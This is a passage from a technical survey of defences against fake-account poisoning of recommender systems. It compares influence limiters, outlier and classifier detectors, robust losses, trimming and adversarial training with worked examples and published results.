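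For example, with c = 1 and n = 100, each account starts with a credit of 0.01. Suppose the prediction is 0.5 and an honest rater with full influence would raise it to 0.9. The limiter lets the rater raise it only to 0.504. If the customer likes the item, the squared error falls from 0.250 to 0.246 and the rater's credit rises to 0.014. If the same happens with every later item, the rater gains full influence after 15 items. A new fake account that tries to push a bad item from 0.5 to 1 moves the prediction only to 0.505 and loses half its credit.

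The limit applies only to net damage over all items, so an attacker could enter 15 helpful ratings and then use the credit to push one product with full influence. A seller who cares about only that product might find this worth the effort. The helpful ratings would have to improve on the existing prediction, so agreeing with everyone else would earn little credit.

Resnick and Sami also note that the limiter measures only the immediate change in a prediction, while a rating can affect how the recommender uses later ratings. An attacker who knows the algorithm could exploit this. The limiter also gets no information from items the customer never rates, which helps nuke attacks, since people seldom try items the system has hidden from them.

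Restricting new accounts also discards useful information from honest ones. Resnick and Sami proved that the extra error from limiting one honest rater, summed over all the items that person rates, is at most proportional to log(n/c). This bound grows slowly with n, the number of fake accounts. In the example, raising n from 100 to 10,000 increases the number of items needed for full influence from 15 to 29.

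In 2008 they proved that no other algorithm can avoid this loss of information. In the worst case, any (n, c)-robust recommender must discard an amount of information proportional to log(n/c) from every genuine rater. The proof considers attackers who rate at random. Some of them will look well informed for a while by chance, and the system needs many ratings to tell them apart from people who are well informed. If attackers can create unlimited fake accounts, a robust system must ignore all ratings.

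Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2009), in *Rating Aggregation in Collaborative Filtering Systems*, conclude from this result that the limiter's robustness has a serious drawback. It is certainly serious when data are sparse. The average MovieLens 100K user has rated 106 films. If two such users chose their films at random, they would have about seven in common, fewer than the 15 that the honest rater in the example needed. Real users share more because they favour popular films, but a rater earns credit only for films they rated before the customer did. Resnick and Sami's summary presents proofs but no experiments on real ratings.

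*DSybil*, by Yu and colleagues, applies a similar principle to sites where people vote for items they like. For each customer, it keeps a separate trust value for every voter. If the combined trust of an item's voters reaches a threshold, the system recommends that item. If no item reaches the threshold, it recommends one at random. When a random pick turns out to be good, its voters' trust doubles, and voters who had none receive a small amount. When any recommended item turns out to be bad, its voters' trust halves.

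An account, fake or genuine, gains no trust by voting for an item that has already reached the threshold, because the customer did not need further help to find it. Yu and colleagues proved that the number of bad recommendations grows only with the logarithm of M, the largest number of fake accounts that vote on any one item. This is compatible with Resnick and Sami's result, because *DSybil* can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts over time only if M has a limit. To enforce that limit during a severe attack, *DSybil* would require every voting account to solve a one-minute computing puzzle each week.

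Yu and colleagues evaluated *DSybil* on a year of Digg data, with 44.7 million votes on 36,103 stories. Even with ten billion fake votes per story, only about 12 per cent of recommendations would be bad. That share would fall to 6 per cent for a reader who had used the system for a day before the attack began, and to 4 per cent after a month. These results depend on a few people voting a great deal. For a reader who shared the tastes of 1 per cent of users, fewer than five like-minded voters covered 60 per cent of the stories. If everyone had voted equally often, covering that many stories would have taken about 240 voters. The researchers state that the system is not yet suitable for five-star ratings.

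### Learning from a clean reference sample

A small clean sample can also help a system judge contributions without waiting for customers' reactions. *FLTrust* (2020) uses one in federated learning, where many participants train a model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server. Earlier defences compared participants' changes with each other and removed outliers, but attackers found ways around them. In *FLTrust*, the operator manually collects a small set of clean examples, and the server trains its own model on them as a reference for deciding which changes to trust. The method is for machine learning in general, so the paper doesn't show whether it works for recommenders.

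*SemanticShield* (2025) does work with recommender data, and uses a clean sample to teach a language model to recognise fake accounts. Its developers ran six attack methods on each of three data sets, aiming each method separately at unpopular, popular and randomly selected items, which produced 54 groups of fake users. They then trained the model on these fake users and an equal number of genuine users from the same data.

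An operator using this approach would have to be sure that the users labelled genuine really are. If an earlier attack left fake accounts in the sample, the detector would learn to accept similar ones. Even a clean sample gives no information about new kinds of attack, so the detector learns fake behaviour only from the methods its developers chose to simulate.

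## Finding and removing suspicious profiles before training

An operator who has too few trusted ratings can still examine accounts and leave suspicious ones out of training. Most methods for this compare each account's ratings with everyone else's. They work only if fake accounts differ measurably from real ones. Researchers often describe the fakes as outliers, which fits some attacks much better than others.

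### Whether fake accounts are outliers

An outlier is normally a data point far from the rest. An account that gives random ratings to random films may fit this definition. But an average-pattern account gives each filler film roughly that film's average rating, so apart from its rating of the target, it lies closer to the centre of the data than most real users. Real users have favourites and dislikes, and some love films that almost everyone else hates.

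Genuine users can also act together. In autumn 2008, many fans of the video game Spore used its product page to protest against its copy-protection software. Their ratings probably distorted recommendations for a while, but the accounts were real. A single unusual profile is therefore weak evidence of an attack. A group of accounts is stronger evidence if they share a target and seem to have chosen their other ratings by the same method.

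### Two scores for a single account

Many detectors start with two scores, for which Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2015), in *Shilling Attacks Detection in Recommender Systems Based on Target Item Analysis*, give formulas. Rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA) measures how far an account's ratings are from the item averages, with more weight on items that have few ratings:

RDMA(u) = { Σ |r(u,i) − m(i)| / n(i) } / N(u)

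Here m(i) is the average rating of item i, n(i) is the number of ratings it has, and N(u) is the number of items that account u has rated. The other score, DegSim, is the average correlation between an account and the k accounts most similar to it:

DegSim(u) = Σ w(u,v) / k

In the example below, films A to D have 200 ratings each and film E has 10. One of the two fake accounts follows the average pattern and pushes film E. The other gives random filler ratings and pushes film A. Each fake account's DegSim is its average correlation with the two genuine users.

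| | A | B | C | D | E | RDMA | DegSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | | |
| Genuine user 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | – | 0.0013 | 0.83 |
| Genuine user 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | – | 0.0025 | 0.83 |
| Average-pattern account | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.0600 | 0.96 |
| Random-pattern account | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | – | 0.0063 | 0.16 |

RDMA identifies the average-pattern account, which rated film E 3 points above an average based on only ten ratings. The random-pattern account has a much lower RDMA because its target is popular, but its low DegSim identifies it as suspicious.

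Researchers disagree about which DegSim values are suspicious. Zhou and colleagues expect fake accounts to have low values, because randomly chosen fillers have little in common with anyone's real taste. Other detectors flag unusually high values, because attackers design profiles to resemble many users. The example contains one account of each type. Zhou and colleagues first flag accounts with high RDMA and low DegSim, a step that would probably miss both. They use a modified similarity score for bandwagon and segment attacks.

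An attacker can also easily lower an account's RDMA score by adding filler ratings. If the average-pattern account rated 49 fillers at exactly their averages instead of four, its score would fall from 0.060 to 0.006. A real customer who loved film E and rated the other four films at their averages would score 0.060, the same as the fake account.

### Principal components and accounts that add little

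Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, wanted a detector that needed no labelled examples of fake accounts. One of the resulting methods uses principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises a large table of data by a few underlying patterns, called components. The method treats each account as a variable and looks for accounts that the summary could do without:

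1. Standardise each account's ratings, so that accounts are comparable, and enter zero for unrated items.
2. Calculate the covariance between every pair of accounts, which measures how far their ratings vary together.
3. Find the principal components of the resulting matrix. Each component gives every account a weight.
4. For each account, add up its squared weights on the first few components.
5. Flag the r accounts with the smallest totals.

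Because unrated items count as zero, two accounts' covariance depends heavily on which items they have both rated. Most real users have rated some of the same popular films. A program that picks filler items at random produces accounts that are built the same way but add little to the main patterns of covariance.

Suppose four genuine accounts correlate with one another at 0.6, two fake accounts correlate with each other at 0.5, and every fake account correlates with every genuine one at 0.1. On the first component, each genuine account has a squared weight of 0.24 and each fake one has 0.02. With r = 2, the method flags the two fake accounts.

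Including the second component would reverse the result, because that component mainly describes the two fake accounts. Their totals would rise to 0.50, compared with 0.25 for the genuine accounts. In a large data set, genuine users normally determine the first few components, but a big enough group of nearly identical fake accounts could produce its own component.

Other detectors use PCA to find outliers. On Facebook data, for example, researchers used a few principal components to model how normal users behave, then flagged accounts that deviated strongly from the model. Mehta's method instead flags accounts whose removal would hardly change the principal components.

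On MovieLens 100K, the PCA method performed very well against average-pattern attacks with an attack size of 10 per cent. It also worked against attacks that mixed random, average and bandwagon profiles. A related method sorted accounts into clusters and removed the tightest one. It chose the wrong cluster about one time in five, which limited its recall to 80 per cent. It was less effective against weaker attacks because their profiles were spread across several clusters.

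For both methods, the researchers set r, the number of accounts to remove, to the true number of fakes, which an operator would not know. Suppose an operator with 943 genuine users expects an attack size of 10 per cent and sets r to 94. If there are only nine fake accounts, even a perfect ranking removes 85 genuine users. If there is no attack, all 94 removed accounts are genuine. If the operator instead sets r to 9 when there are 94 fakes, at least 85 fakes remain.

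Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Detection Of Shilling Attack In Collaborative Filtering Recommender System*, combined PCA with measures of data complexity so that the operator need not choose this number in advance. An algorithm called UnRAP avoids the choice by looking for the target item. It gives each account the score

H(u) = Σ [r(u,i) − m(i) − m(u) + m]² / Σ [r(u,i) − m(u)]²

where m(u) is the account's average rating and m is the average of all ratings. UnRAP takes the ten accounts with the highest scores and treats the item on which they deviate most as the probable target. It then slides a window of ten accounts down the ranking, one account at a time, until the combined deviation of the accounts in the window on that item reaches zero. From the accounts it has passed, it clears any that did not rate the item or deviated in the opposite direction. UnRAP did particularly well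 against medium-sized attacks, but everything depends on finding the right target among the top ten accounts.

### Trained classifiers, statistical tests and disguises

An operator with examples of fake and genuine profiles can train a classifier to tell them apart. In *Classification features for attack detection in collaborative recommender systems*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2006) found that classifiers whose inputs included features of known attack patterns worked better than general detectors. One such feature is the variance of an account's filler ratings, which helps detect average-pattern attacks. Another is the difference between the account's average ratings for suspected targets and for fillers, which helps detect bandwagon attacks.

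The researchers compared three classifiers on average-pattern attacks of 1 per cent. The first classified each account by the nine most similar labelled profiles, the second was a decision tree, and the third was a support vector machine, which drew a boundary between fake and genuine profiles. The decision tree and the support vector machine found nearly all the fakes but flagged more genuine users than the nearest-profile method. The support vector machine had the best overall balance, and after it filtered the data, attacks smaller than 10 per cent caused no prediction shift.

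Attackers can alter their fake profiles to look less like the examples the classifier was trained on. Williams tested three methods of doing this. Noise injection adds random amounts to the ratings, user shifting raises or lowers some of them to make the fake accounts less alike, and target shifting gives the target a rating one step away from the extreme. In the example with film E, target shifting would reduce the fake account's RDMA from 0.060 to 0.040, but it would also reduce how far the account could raise the film's predicted rating.

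Another approach starts from probabilities. Hurley, Cheng and Zhang (2009), in *Statistical attack detection*, built statistical models of genuine and fake profiles. A test of this type flags an account when

P(its ratings | fake) / P(its ratings | genuine) > t

The operator chooses t to set the false-alarm rate. If both models are correct, no other test finds more fakes at the same false-alarm rate. The approach worked very well against random, average and bandwagon attacks.

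Suppose half of all genuine users have rated each of five best-sellers, independently of the other four, while fake accounts rate a random 3 per cent of all items. The chance that an account has rated none of the five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, if it is genuine and 0.97⁵, or about 86 per cent, if it is fake. The absence of these ratings alone makes the ratio about 27, before the test uses the values of any ratings.

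Hurley and colleagues pointed out that PCA depends on the same difference in how people and programs choose items. An attacker can reduce that difference with the average-over-popular attack, which takes all its fillers from the most popular items. If it uses the top tenth of the catalogue, a fake account that rates 3 per cent of all items has a 30 per cent chance of rating each best-seller. Only 17 per cent of the fakes would then have rated none of them, and the ratio for such an account falls to about 5. The attack evaded PCA, but Hurley's group then detected it by modelling rating behaviour as a mixture of several normal distributions, both with and without labelled examples.

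PCA can also miss fake profiles that do not resemble one another. *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems* (2009) describes such profiles, which can still influence recommenders that first group users by taste. At an attack size of 5 per cent, they increased the number of predicted ratings of at least 4 by 40 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for an ordinary average-pattern attack. Spreading the fake profiles over many groups of users both disguised them and made the attack effective.

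### Accounts that a model learns unusually fast

Mu, Liu and colleagues, in *Trust-GRS* (2025), look for fake accounts by tracking the model's error, or loss, during training instead of examining the ratings. Their method is for recommenders that treat users and items as points in a network and update each point from its neighbours. The loss falls for every account as training proceeds, but across nine attacks on data from Douban, it fell faster for fake data than for genuine data in the early rounds. Mu and colleagues suspect this is because fake accounts are few and similar in structure.

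The first attempt removed the data with the lowest loss after five rounds, then restarted training from scratch. The next table shows what it removed in a test with one of the attacks.

| Share of data removed | Fake | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 98% | 2% |
| 5% | 81% | 18% |
| 10% | 65% | 35% |

If the attack was the researchers' standard size of 5 per cent, these shares cannot refer to accounts, because at most half of the removed tenth could be fake. Removal did not work well. As Mu and colleagues removed more data, the attack weakened, but the targets still appeared in recommendations and recommendation quality fell by up to 41 per cent.

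Trust-GRS therefore uses the low-loss accounts only as a clue to the target items. It proceeds as follows:

1. Train for five rounds and take the 0.5 per cent of data with the lowest loss as a sample of probable fakes.
2. Rank the items in this sample with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. Items that many of the sampled accounts share come out on top.
3. Rescale the results from 0 to 1, then treat every item above a threshold, normally 0.6, as fake and all others as genuine.
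4. Give each account the average score of its items.
5. Train on the full data, reducing the influence of accounts and items with high scores.

A fake account with five targets among 50 items scores only 0.10 in step 4, which means that much of the protection must come from the item scores. An attacker might exploit this by crudely promoting a competitor's product so that Trust-GRS treats it as a target and suppresses it.

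Mu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on each of three data sets, MovieLens 1M, Douban and Epinions, each promoting five unpopular items. On a basic network recommender without a defence, the targets' hit ratio for lists of 50 was between 0.04 and 1.3 per cent. Trust-GRS reduced it to zero in all 36 tests, while PCA made almost no difference. Most of these attacks were weak even without a defence, so stronger evidence comes from four recommenders that also learn by comparing altered versions of the network. Two of the attacks achieved hit ratios of 1.8 to 9.5 per cent on these recommenders, and Trust-GRS again reduced all of them to zero.

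The threshold matters most against sophisticated attacks. Without a threshold, Trust-GRS reduced the hit ratio of the CLeaR attack on MovieLens 1M only from 0.29 to 0.22 per cent. A threshold of 0.6 stopped the attack completely. But lowering the threshold also makes the method treat more genuine items as fake, which reduced recommendation quality by up to 31 per cent during CLeaR. An operator who does not know which attack is under way would struggle to choose the right value.

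### Small attacks with ordinary-looking accounts

The newest detectors are for attacks that use few accounts and imitate real users closely. STOP, the detector Feng, Yang and colleagues present in *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?* (2026), describes each user by activity, average rating, ratings of popular and unpopular items, and deviation from each item's usual ratings. It then links users who have rated at least ten items in common and discards links that look accidental. It also separates lasting similarities from short-term ones, since a coordinated attack on one item is more likely to produce short-lived similarity.

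Finally, STOP places each user at some distance d from a centre and learns an inner radius a and an outer radius b. Its score is

s = (d − b) · (d − a)

and it flags the user if s is positive. With a = 1 and b = 2, a user at distance 1.5 scores −0.25 and passes. Users at 0.5 and 2.5 both score 0.75, so STOP flags both. This means that an account can be suspicious because it is too close to the centre as well as because it is too far away.

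Feng and colleagues tested STOP on 450 simulated attack data sets based on MovieLens 1M, FilmTrust and Douban. Most attack sizes were 0.35, 1 or 1.65 per cent, which on MovieLens meant 20, 60 or 100 fake accounts with 20 to 50 ratings each. STOP found at least 97 per cent of the fakes in all but one of the reported comparisons and never flagged more than 1 per cent of genuine users. On average, its detection rate was 12.34 per cent higher than that of the five other detectors, and its false-alarm rate was 2.75 per cent lower.

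The exception was an attack called AIA on unpopular films in FilmTrust, which used only six fake accounts. STOP found 71 per cent of them on average. The researchers then reduced the attack size on Douban to three fake accounts. STOP found all of the accounts created by AUSH and Leg-UP, but none of those created by AIA, CLeaR, bandwagon or random attacks. With six accounts, only AIA still went undetected.

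Feng and colleagues argue that attacks this small do not substantially damage the recommender, citing a drop in its overall hit ratio from 0.788 to 0.779 with three AIA accounts. That ratio measures how well the system recommends items in general, so it cannot show whether three accounts were enough to promote an obscure target.

STOP may also be too slow for a large service because it compares every pair of users. It took 32 minutes on a version of MovieLens 1M with 5,950 users. If the time grows with the square of the number of users, the same server would need about 21 months for a million users. An operator could run STOP on smaller groups, such as everyone who recently rated a particular item, but Feng and colleagues did not test that.

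STOP also found suspicious accounts with extreme ratings and contradictory reviews in unlabelled data from Amazon and two Chinese services. Nobody can calculate how many were fake without knowing who owned them.

### How many genuine users a filter removes

In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 accounts are fake. A detector that finds 95 per cent of the fakes but also flags 5 per cent of genuine users removes 95 fakes and 495 genuine users, or about five genuine users for every fake. If only ten accounts are fake, the ratio rises to more than 50 to one. Removing no more than one genuine user for every ten fakes in the original example would require a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent.

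The next table applies the rates that Feng and colleagues measured to an AIA attack with 60 fake accounts, randomly chosen targets and 5,950 genuine MovieLens users. CNN-BAG combines several neural networks, while CoDetector and DegreeSAD classify accounts by features of their ratings. FAP spreads suspicion through the links between users and items, and GAD is a network-based detector.

| Detector | Fakes found | Genuine users flagged | Genuine users per fake |
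|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-BAG | 60 | 440 | 7.3 |
| CoDetector | 52 | 71 | 1.4 |
| DegreeSAD | 12 | 48 | 4.1 |
| FAP | 21 | 36 | 1.7 |
| GAD | 60 | 101 | 1.7 |
| STOP | 60 | fewer than 3 | less than 0.1 |

CNN-BAG detects every fake profile here, but 88 per cent of the accounts it flags belong to real people. STOP is the only method accurate enough for automatic removal, and only if its results on simulated attacks also hold for real ones.

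Wrongly removing users makes predictions worse. In the tests of the three classifiers, filtering increased MAE by less than 0.05. An increase near that limit would exceed any caused by Lam and Riedl's attacks, which raised MAE by at most 0.023. Another filter, which removes suspicious neighbours during prediction, increased MAE by about 10 per cent when there was no attack. An operator who filters before every retraining loses some accuracy each time, whether or not anyone is attacking.

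A second check can remove many of the genuine users from the list of suspects. Zhou and colleagues look for items to which an unusually large number of suspects gave the highest or lowest rating, then keep only the suspects who gave that rating on the list. In the example with 590 suspects, suppose all 95 fakes and 1 per cent of the genuine users gave an obscure film the top rating. The list would then shrink to 95 fakes and five genuine users.

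However, their rule uses a fixed count. If a fifth of the genuine users among the suspects gave a popular film the top mark, that film would have 99 top marks and would look like a target. Comparing each count with the share of all users who gave the same mark would avoid this mistake. Zhou and colleagues also set the threshold by assuming that an effective attack needs more than 20 accounts, although the segment attack on horror fans described earlier needed only about ten.

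The errors are unlikely to fall evenly across the catalogue. RDMA gives the most weight to items with few ratings, so it tends to flag people who like obscure films. If a filter removes three of the seven genuine users who rated such a film, the remaining four are less likely to outweigh the next group of fake accounts. To limit the harm to genuine users who are flagged, the operator can leave their ratings out of training without closing their accounts. In matrix factorisation, the system can calculate a flagged user's factors after training, with the item factors fixed, so the user still receives personal recommendations but cannot affect anyone else's.

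## Reducing the weight of outlying ratings during training

Damping gives less weight in training to ratings that fit the model badly. An operator can use it instead of removing suspicious accounts. The idea comes from robust statistics, which since the 1960s has developed estimates that a few wrong data points cannot distort much. Damping works best when fake ratings are a small minority of an item's ratings, which is often not the case for new and obscure items.

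### How one large error dominates the fit

Matrix factorisation chooses the factors that minimise Σ c(u,i) · [r(u,i) − p(u,i)]². The formula squares each residual, the difference between a rating and its prediction, so large residuals count for much more than small ones.

Suppose nine genuine ratings of a film each differ from their predictions by 0.5 and one fake rating differs by 3. The genuine ratings together add 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 to the total squared error, and the fake one adds 9, which is 80 per cent of the error from these ten ratings. Training adjusts the factors in small steps, and each rating's effect is proportional to its difference from its prediction, so the fake rating has six times the effect of any genuine one.

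The Huber loss, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, limits this pull. For a residual e and a threshold τ, it is

e²/2 if |e| ≤ τ

τ·|e| − τ²/2 if |e| > τ

This has the same effect as giving each rating the weight

c = 1 if |e| ≤ τ, and c = τ/|e| if |e| > τ

The operator first fits the model with equal weights, then repeatedly calculates the residuals, sets new weights and refits until the result stops changing. With τ = 1, a rating with a residual of 3 gets a weight of 1/3, so its influence on the fit (weight times residual) falls from 3 to 1. Statisticians call methods that replace the squared error in this way M-estimators.

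In *Robust collaborative filtering* (2007), Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl based a matrix factorisation algorithm on M-estimators. They concluded that M-estimators "do not add significant stability" to recommendations. Their algorithm could still recommend better than existing ones, so limiting the influence of large errors does not seem to have reduced accuracy.

### When the fake ratings fit better than the genuine ones

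The five-star scale probably explains this disappointing result, because it limits how extreme a fake rating can be. In other fields, a single faulty measurement may be off by a factor of a thousand, but a rating can differ from its prediction by at most 4 stars. Attackers compensate by submitting many fake ratings, and an M-estimator limits the influence of each rating but not how many there are.

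In the earlier example, a film has five 1s, ten 2s and five 3s, and the model predicts the same rating for everyone. The table shows that prediction after an attacker adds fake 5s. If the model minimizes the absolute error, |e|, it predicts the median rating.

| Fake ratings | Squared error | Huber loss, τ = 1 | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.27 | 2.00 |
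| 8 | 2.86 | 2.53 | 2.00 |
| 16 | 3.33 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| 30 | 3.80 | 4.33 | 5.00 |

With four fake ratings, the Huber loss roughly halves the shift. Each fake rating gets a weight of 0.37, genuine ratings of 1 get 0.79, and the other genuine ratings keep their full weight.

With 30 fake ratings, the Huber loss makes the attack more effective. The prediction is so close to 5 that every fake rating gets its full weight. The genuine ratings are now the outliers, and their weights fall to 0.30 for the 1s, 0.43 for the 2s and 0.75 for the 3s. The absolute error does even worse, because the median is one of the fake ratings.

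In a full matrix factorisation, fake ratings may fit even better, because training adjusts each fake account's own factors to match the ratings it entered. Fake ratings can also easily outnumber genuine ones. The eleven least-rated films that Lam and Riedl targeted had an average of about 29 genuine ratings each, compared with up to 100 fake ones.

### Later robust losses

A robust loss can work well when fake ratings are in the minority. RDMC resisted the nuke attacks on a popular film described earlier, and it did so with three different losses. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* reports average prediction shifts close to zero with a smooth version of the Huber loss, the absolute error, and an absolute error capped at 2 stars.

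However, the fake accounts numbered only 10 to 20 per cent of the film's existing ratings, which would be two to four fake ratings for the film in the table. The test also excluded films with fewer than 20 ratings, so it doesn't show whether RDMC can protect obscure ones.

RDMC predicts whole-star ratings, which can hide small shifts. This cannot fully explain its success, because a version of Soft-Impute that also predicts whole-star ratings still shifted under attack.

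Without an attack, RDMC had an MAE of about 0.73, compared with 0.69 for the whole-star version of Soft-Impute. That difference is larger than the rise in MAE from any of Lam and Riedl's attacks. But on song ratings from Yahoo! Music, RDMC was more accurate than both versions of Soft-Impute, so whether it loses accuracy depends on the data.

*Scalable Robust Matrix Factorization with Nonconvex Loss* (2017) uses losses that level off for very large residuals. These losses gave the lowest RMSE of the methods compared on three MovieLens data sets. To simulate an attack, the researchers picked 3 per cent of the films at random and changed all the ratings of each to either the lowest or the highest mark. Those films had no genuine ratings left to learn from, so at best the test shows that the damage did not spread to other films.

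### Dropping the worst-fitting ratings

Trimming goes further than the Huber loss by reducing the weight of the worst-fitting ratings to zero:

1. Fit the model to all ratings.
2. Calculate the squared residual of each rating.
3. Leave out the ratings with the largest residuals, for example the worst 5 per cent.
4. Fit the model to the rest, then recalculate the residuals of all ratings, including those left out.
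5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the same ratings are left out twice in a row.

This method is least trimmed squares, which Cheng and Hurley (2010) applied to recommenders in *Robust Collaborative Recommendation by Least Trimmed Squares Matrix Factorization*. They reported that it was more robust than M-estimators and beat earlier robust recommenders on both accuracy and robustness.

In the film example, suppose the operator drops the worst-fitting ratings, as many as there are fake ones. With four or eight fake ratings, trimming removes exactly those, and the prediction returns to 2.00. With 30, the first fit predicts 3.80. The worst-fitting ratings are the five 1s and ten 2s, followed by the fake 5s. The operator drops these 15 genuine ratings and 15 of the fake ones, and the model then predicts 4.50. In the next round, all 20 genuine ratings are among the 30 worst, so the operator drops them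 and the model predicts 5.00.

If there is no attack, trimming removes only genuine ratings. Trimming 5 per cent of a million ratings would remove 50,000 of them. These would be the most surprising ones, including high ratings from people who love films that most others dislike.

### Dropping whole accounts and items

Hidano and Kiyomoto's *Recommender Systems Robust to Data Poisoning using Trim Learning* (2020) adapts a trimming method from linear regression to leave out whole accounts and items instead of single ratings. After each fit, the adapted method calculates factors for the omitted accounts and items while holding the rest of the model fixed, then decides again which accounts and items to keep.

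They tested it on MovieLens 1M against the PCA method, which flags accounts that contribute little to the main patterns in the data. An attack size of 10 per cent means 604 fake accounts. The filler size is the share of all films that each fake account rated. In the obfuscated attack, the fake accounts drew their fillers from popular films. Each cell shows the percentage of fake accounts found by trimming, then by PCA.

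| Attack size, filler size | Random | Average | Bandwagon | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10% | 89, 0 | 88, 67 | 79, 73 | 83, 0 |
| 10%, 10% | 94, 1 | 94, 75 | 86, 77 | 92, 11 |
| 20%, 10% | 97, 12 | 97, 76 | 92, 78 | 96, 48 |
| 10%, 5% | 76, 0 | 76, 0 | 32, 6 | 33, 0 |
| 10%, 20% | 100, 71 | 100, 78 | 99, 77 | 100, 72 |

Trimming did better than PCA in every case, often by a wide margin. Against random attacks with an attack size and filler size of 10 per cent, trimming found 94.1 per cent of the fake accounts, while PCA found 1.0 per cent.

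But trimming found only about a third of the bandwagon and obfuscated accounts at a filler size of 5 per cent. Those accounts rated about 185 films each, slightly more than the MovieLens 1M average of 166, so an attacker would not need unusually small profiles to evade the method.

The test also gave the method information that an operator would not have. Hidano and Kiyomoto set the number of accounts to keep at the true number of genuine users, so the method removed one genuine user for each fake account it missed. At a detection rate of 94.1 per cent, it removed about 568 fake accounts and 36 genuine users. Hidano and Kiyomoto also set the number of films to leave out at the number of filler films plus one for the target film. This suggests that all the fake accounts in an attack rated the same filler films, which would make them easier to find as a group.

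Hidano and Kiyomoto did not measure recommendation accuracy or how often the target appeared in lists, so it is unknown how much the method would worsen recommendations when there is no attack. If an operator set the method to remove 604 accounts from a clean version of the data, it would drop a tenth of the genuine users. If the operator also expected a filler size of 10 per cent, it would leave out a tenth of the films, although the system could still recommend those films using the factors calculated for them.

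The method assumes that fake accounts fit the model worse than real ones, because attackers find it hard to imitate real users. But Mu and colleagues found that in their network recommenders, the loss fell faster for fake data in the early rounds of training. In such a system, trimming the worst-fitting accounts at that stage would mainly remove genuine users.

Baker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poison-Tolerant Collaborative Filtering Against Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems*, train on the whole attacked data set instead of removing outliers or searching for the best-fitting part of the data. They report that their scheme was highly robust on joke ratings from the Jester data set, on film data and on shopping data. Their abstract gives no figures for the improvement or for the effect on accuracy without an attack.

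### Smoothing the ratings before training

An operator can also weaken the effect of fake ratings without identifying them. *Low-rank Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks in Recommender Systems* (Entezari and Papalexakis, 2022) splits the rating matrix into small blocks, replaces each block with an approximation built from its strongest patterns, and trains the recommender on the reassembled matrix. Fake accounts are few, so they should contribute mostly to the weak patterns that the approximation leaves out.

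They tested this on Gowalla, a social network where users share their locations. An optimised attack with 131 fake accounts, equal to 1 per cent of the number of genuine users, raised the hit ratio of the targets from 10.2 to 14.2 per cent for lists of 50. The table shows the effect of the smoothing on the attack and on accuracy without an attack.

| Block size | Patterns kept | Targets' hit ratio under attack | Overall recall at 50, no attack |
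|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | – | 14.2% | 0.2895 |
| 100 | 90 | 11.4% | 0.2893 |
| 300 | 80 | 10.9% | 0.2855 |
| 150 | 20 | 10.0% | 0.2609 |

The mildest smoothing removed about 70 per cent of the attack's effect with almost no loss of recall. Smoothing strong enough to remove the whole effect reduced recall by about 10 per cent. However, the targets were among the most popular 5 per cent of places. An obscure target might be harder to protect, because its few genuine visitors also contribute mainly to weak patterns.

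### Training against deliberate disturbances

Adversarial training leaves the ratings alone and tries to make the model less sensitive. In each training step, the system looks for a small change Δ to the model's parameters θ that would increase the error as much as possible, then adjusts θ to reduce the error despite that change. In simplified form:

choose θ to minimise the largest value of Loss(θ + Δ) for any Δ no larger than ε

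The best-known version for recommenders is adversarial personalised ranking (APR), from 2018. It is weak against fake ratings because it prepares the model for disturbances to its parameters, while fake ratings affect what the model learns. If fake ratings have already raised a film's factors, a model that is stable around those factors will keep recommending the film.

In *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2022), adversarial training gave almost no protection to unpopular films on MovieLens 1M. During an average-pattern attack, the target films' hit ratio for lists of 50 was 86.0 per cent without a defence and 85.9 per cent with adversarial training. Adversarial training also reduced the share of users whose list contained their held-out film from 7.2 to 5.2 per cent. Because the method adds disturbances even without an attack,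 it would probably reduce accuracy on clean data too.

Wang, Lian and colleagues had more success by adding plausible ratings to dilute the fake ones. They trained three models together. When two of them predicted the same number of stars for a film that a user had not rated, that prediction became training data for the third. Under the same attack, this reduced the targets' hit ratio to 3.1 per cent. It also raised the accuracy figure to 10.9 per cent, above the 8.4 per cent of an ordinary model trained without an attack. The drawback is the extra computation needed to train three models on much more data.

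Two newer kinds of adversarial training target fake accounts more directly. According to *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, APT adds its own fake users during training to make the model more robust to an attacker's, and PamaCF adjusts the size of the disturbance for each user based on the overall size of that user's factors. A fixed disturbance of 0.2 would change a list of factors with a length of 2 by 10 per cent, but one with a length of 0.5 by 40 per cent. In that study's tests, both methods weakened optimised attacks but did not stop them.

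### Fine-tuning on a user's neighbours

A poisoned model can also be corrected just before it makes a recommendation. Xu, Wu and Lian (2023), in *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense*, do this separately for each user:

1. Train the recommender on all the data as usual.
2. When a user asks for recommendations, find the k users whose factors are closest to that user's.
3. Continue training the model briefly on the data from those k users alone.
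4. Make the recommendations, then restore the original model for the next user.

The extra training is meant to remove the influence that fake accounts elsewhere had on the model. This relies on most neighbours being genuine. If 3 per cent of accounts were fake and they were spread evenly, about 70 per cent of users would have no fake account among 12 neighbours.

The next table gives the target films' hit ratios in recommendation lists of 50, for matrix factorisation on MovieLens 1M. Each attack promoted five unpopular films with fake accounts numbering about 3 per cent of users. AUSH uses a neural network to imitate real profiles, TNA concentrates on influential users, and MixInf estimates how much damage each fake profile would do. RMF is a 2017 version of matrix factorisation with a robust objective.

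| Defence | Random | Average | AUSH | TNA | MixInf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100% |
| APR | 2.9% | 50.1% | 59.6% | 46.2% | 99.5% |
| Least trimmed squares | 67.1% | 59.9% | 40.0% | 79.9% | 20.0% |
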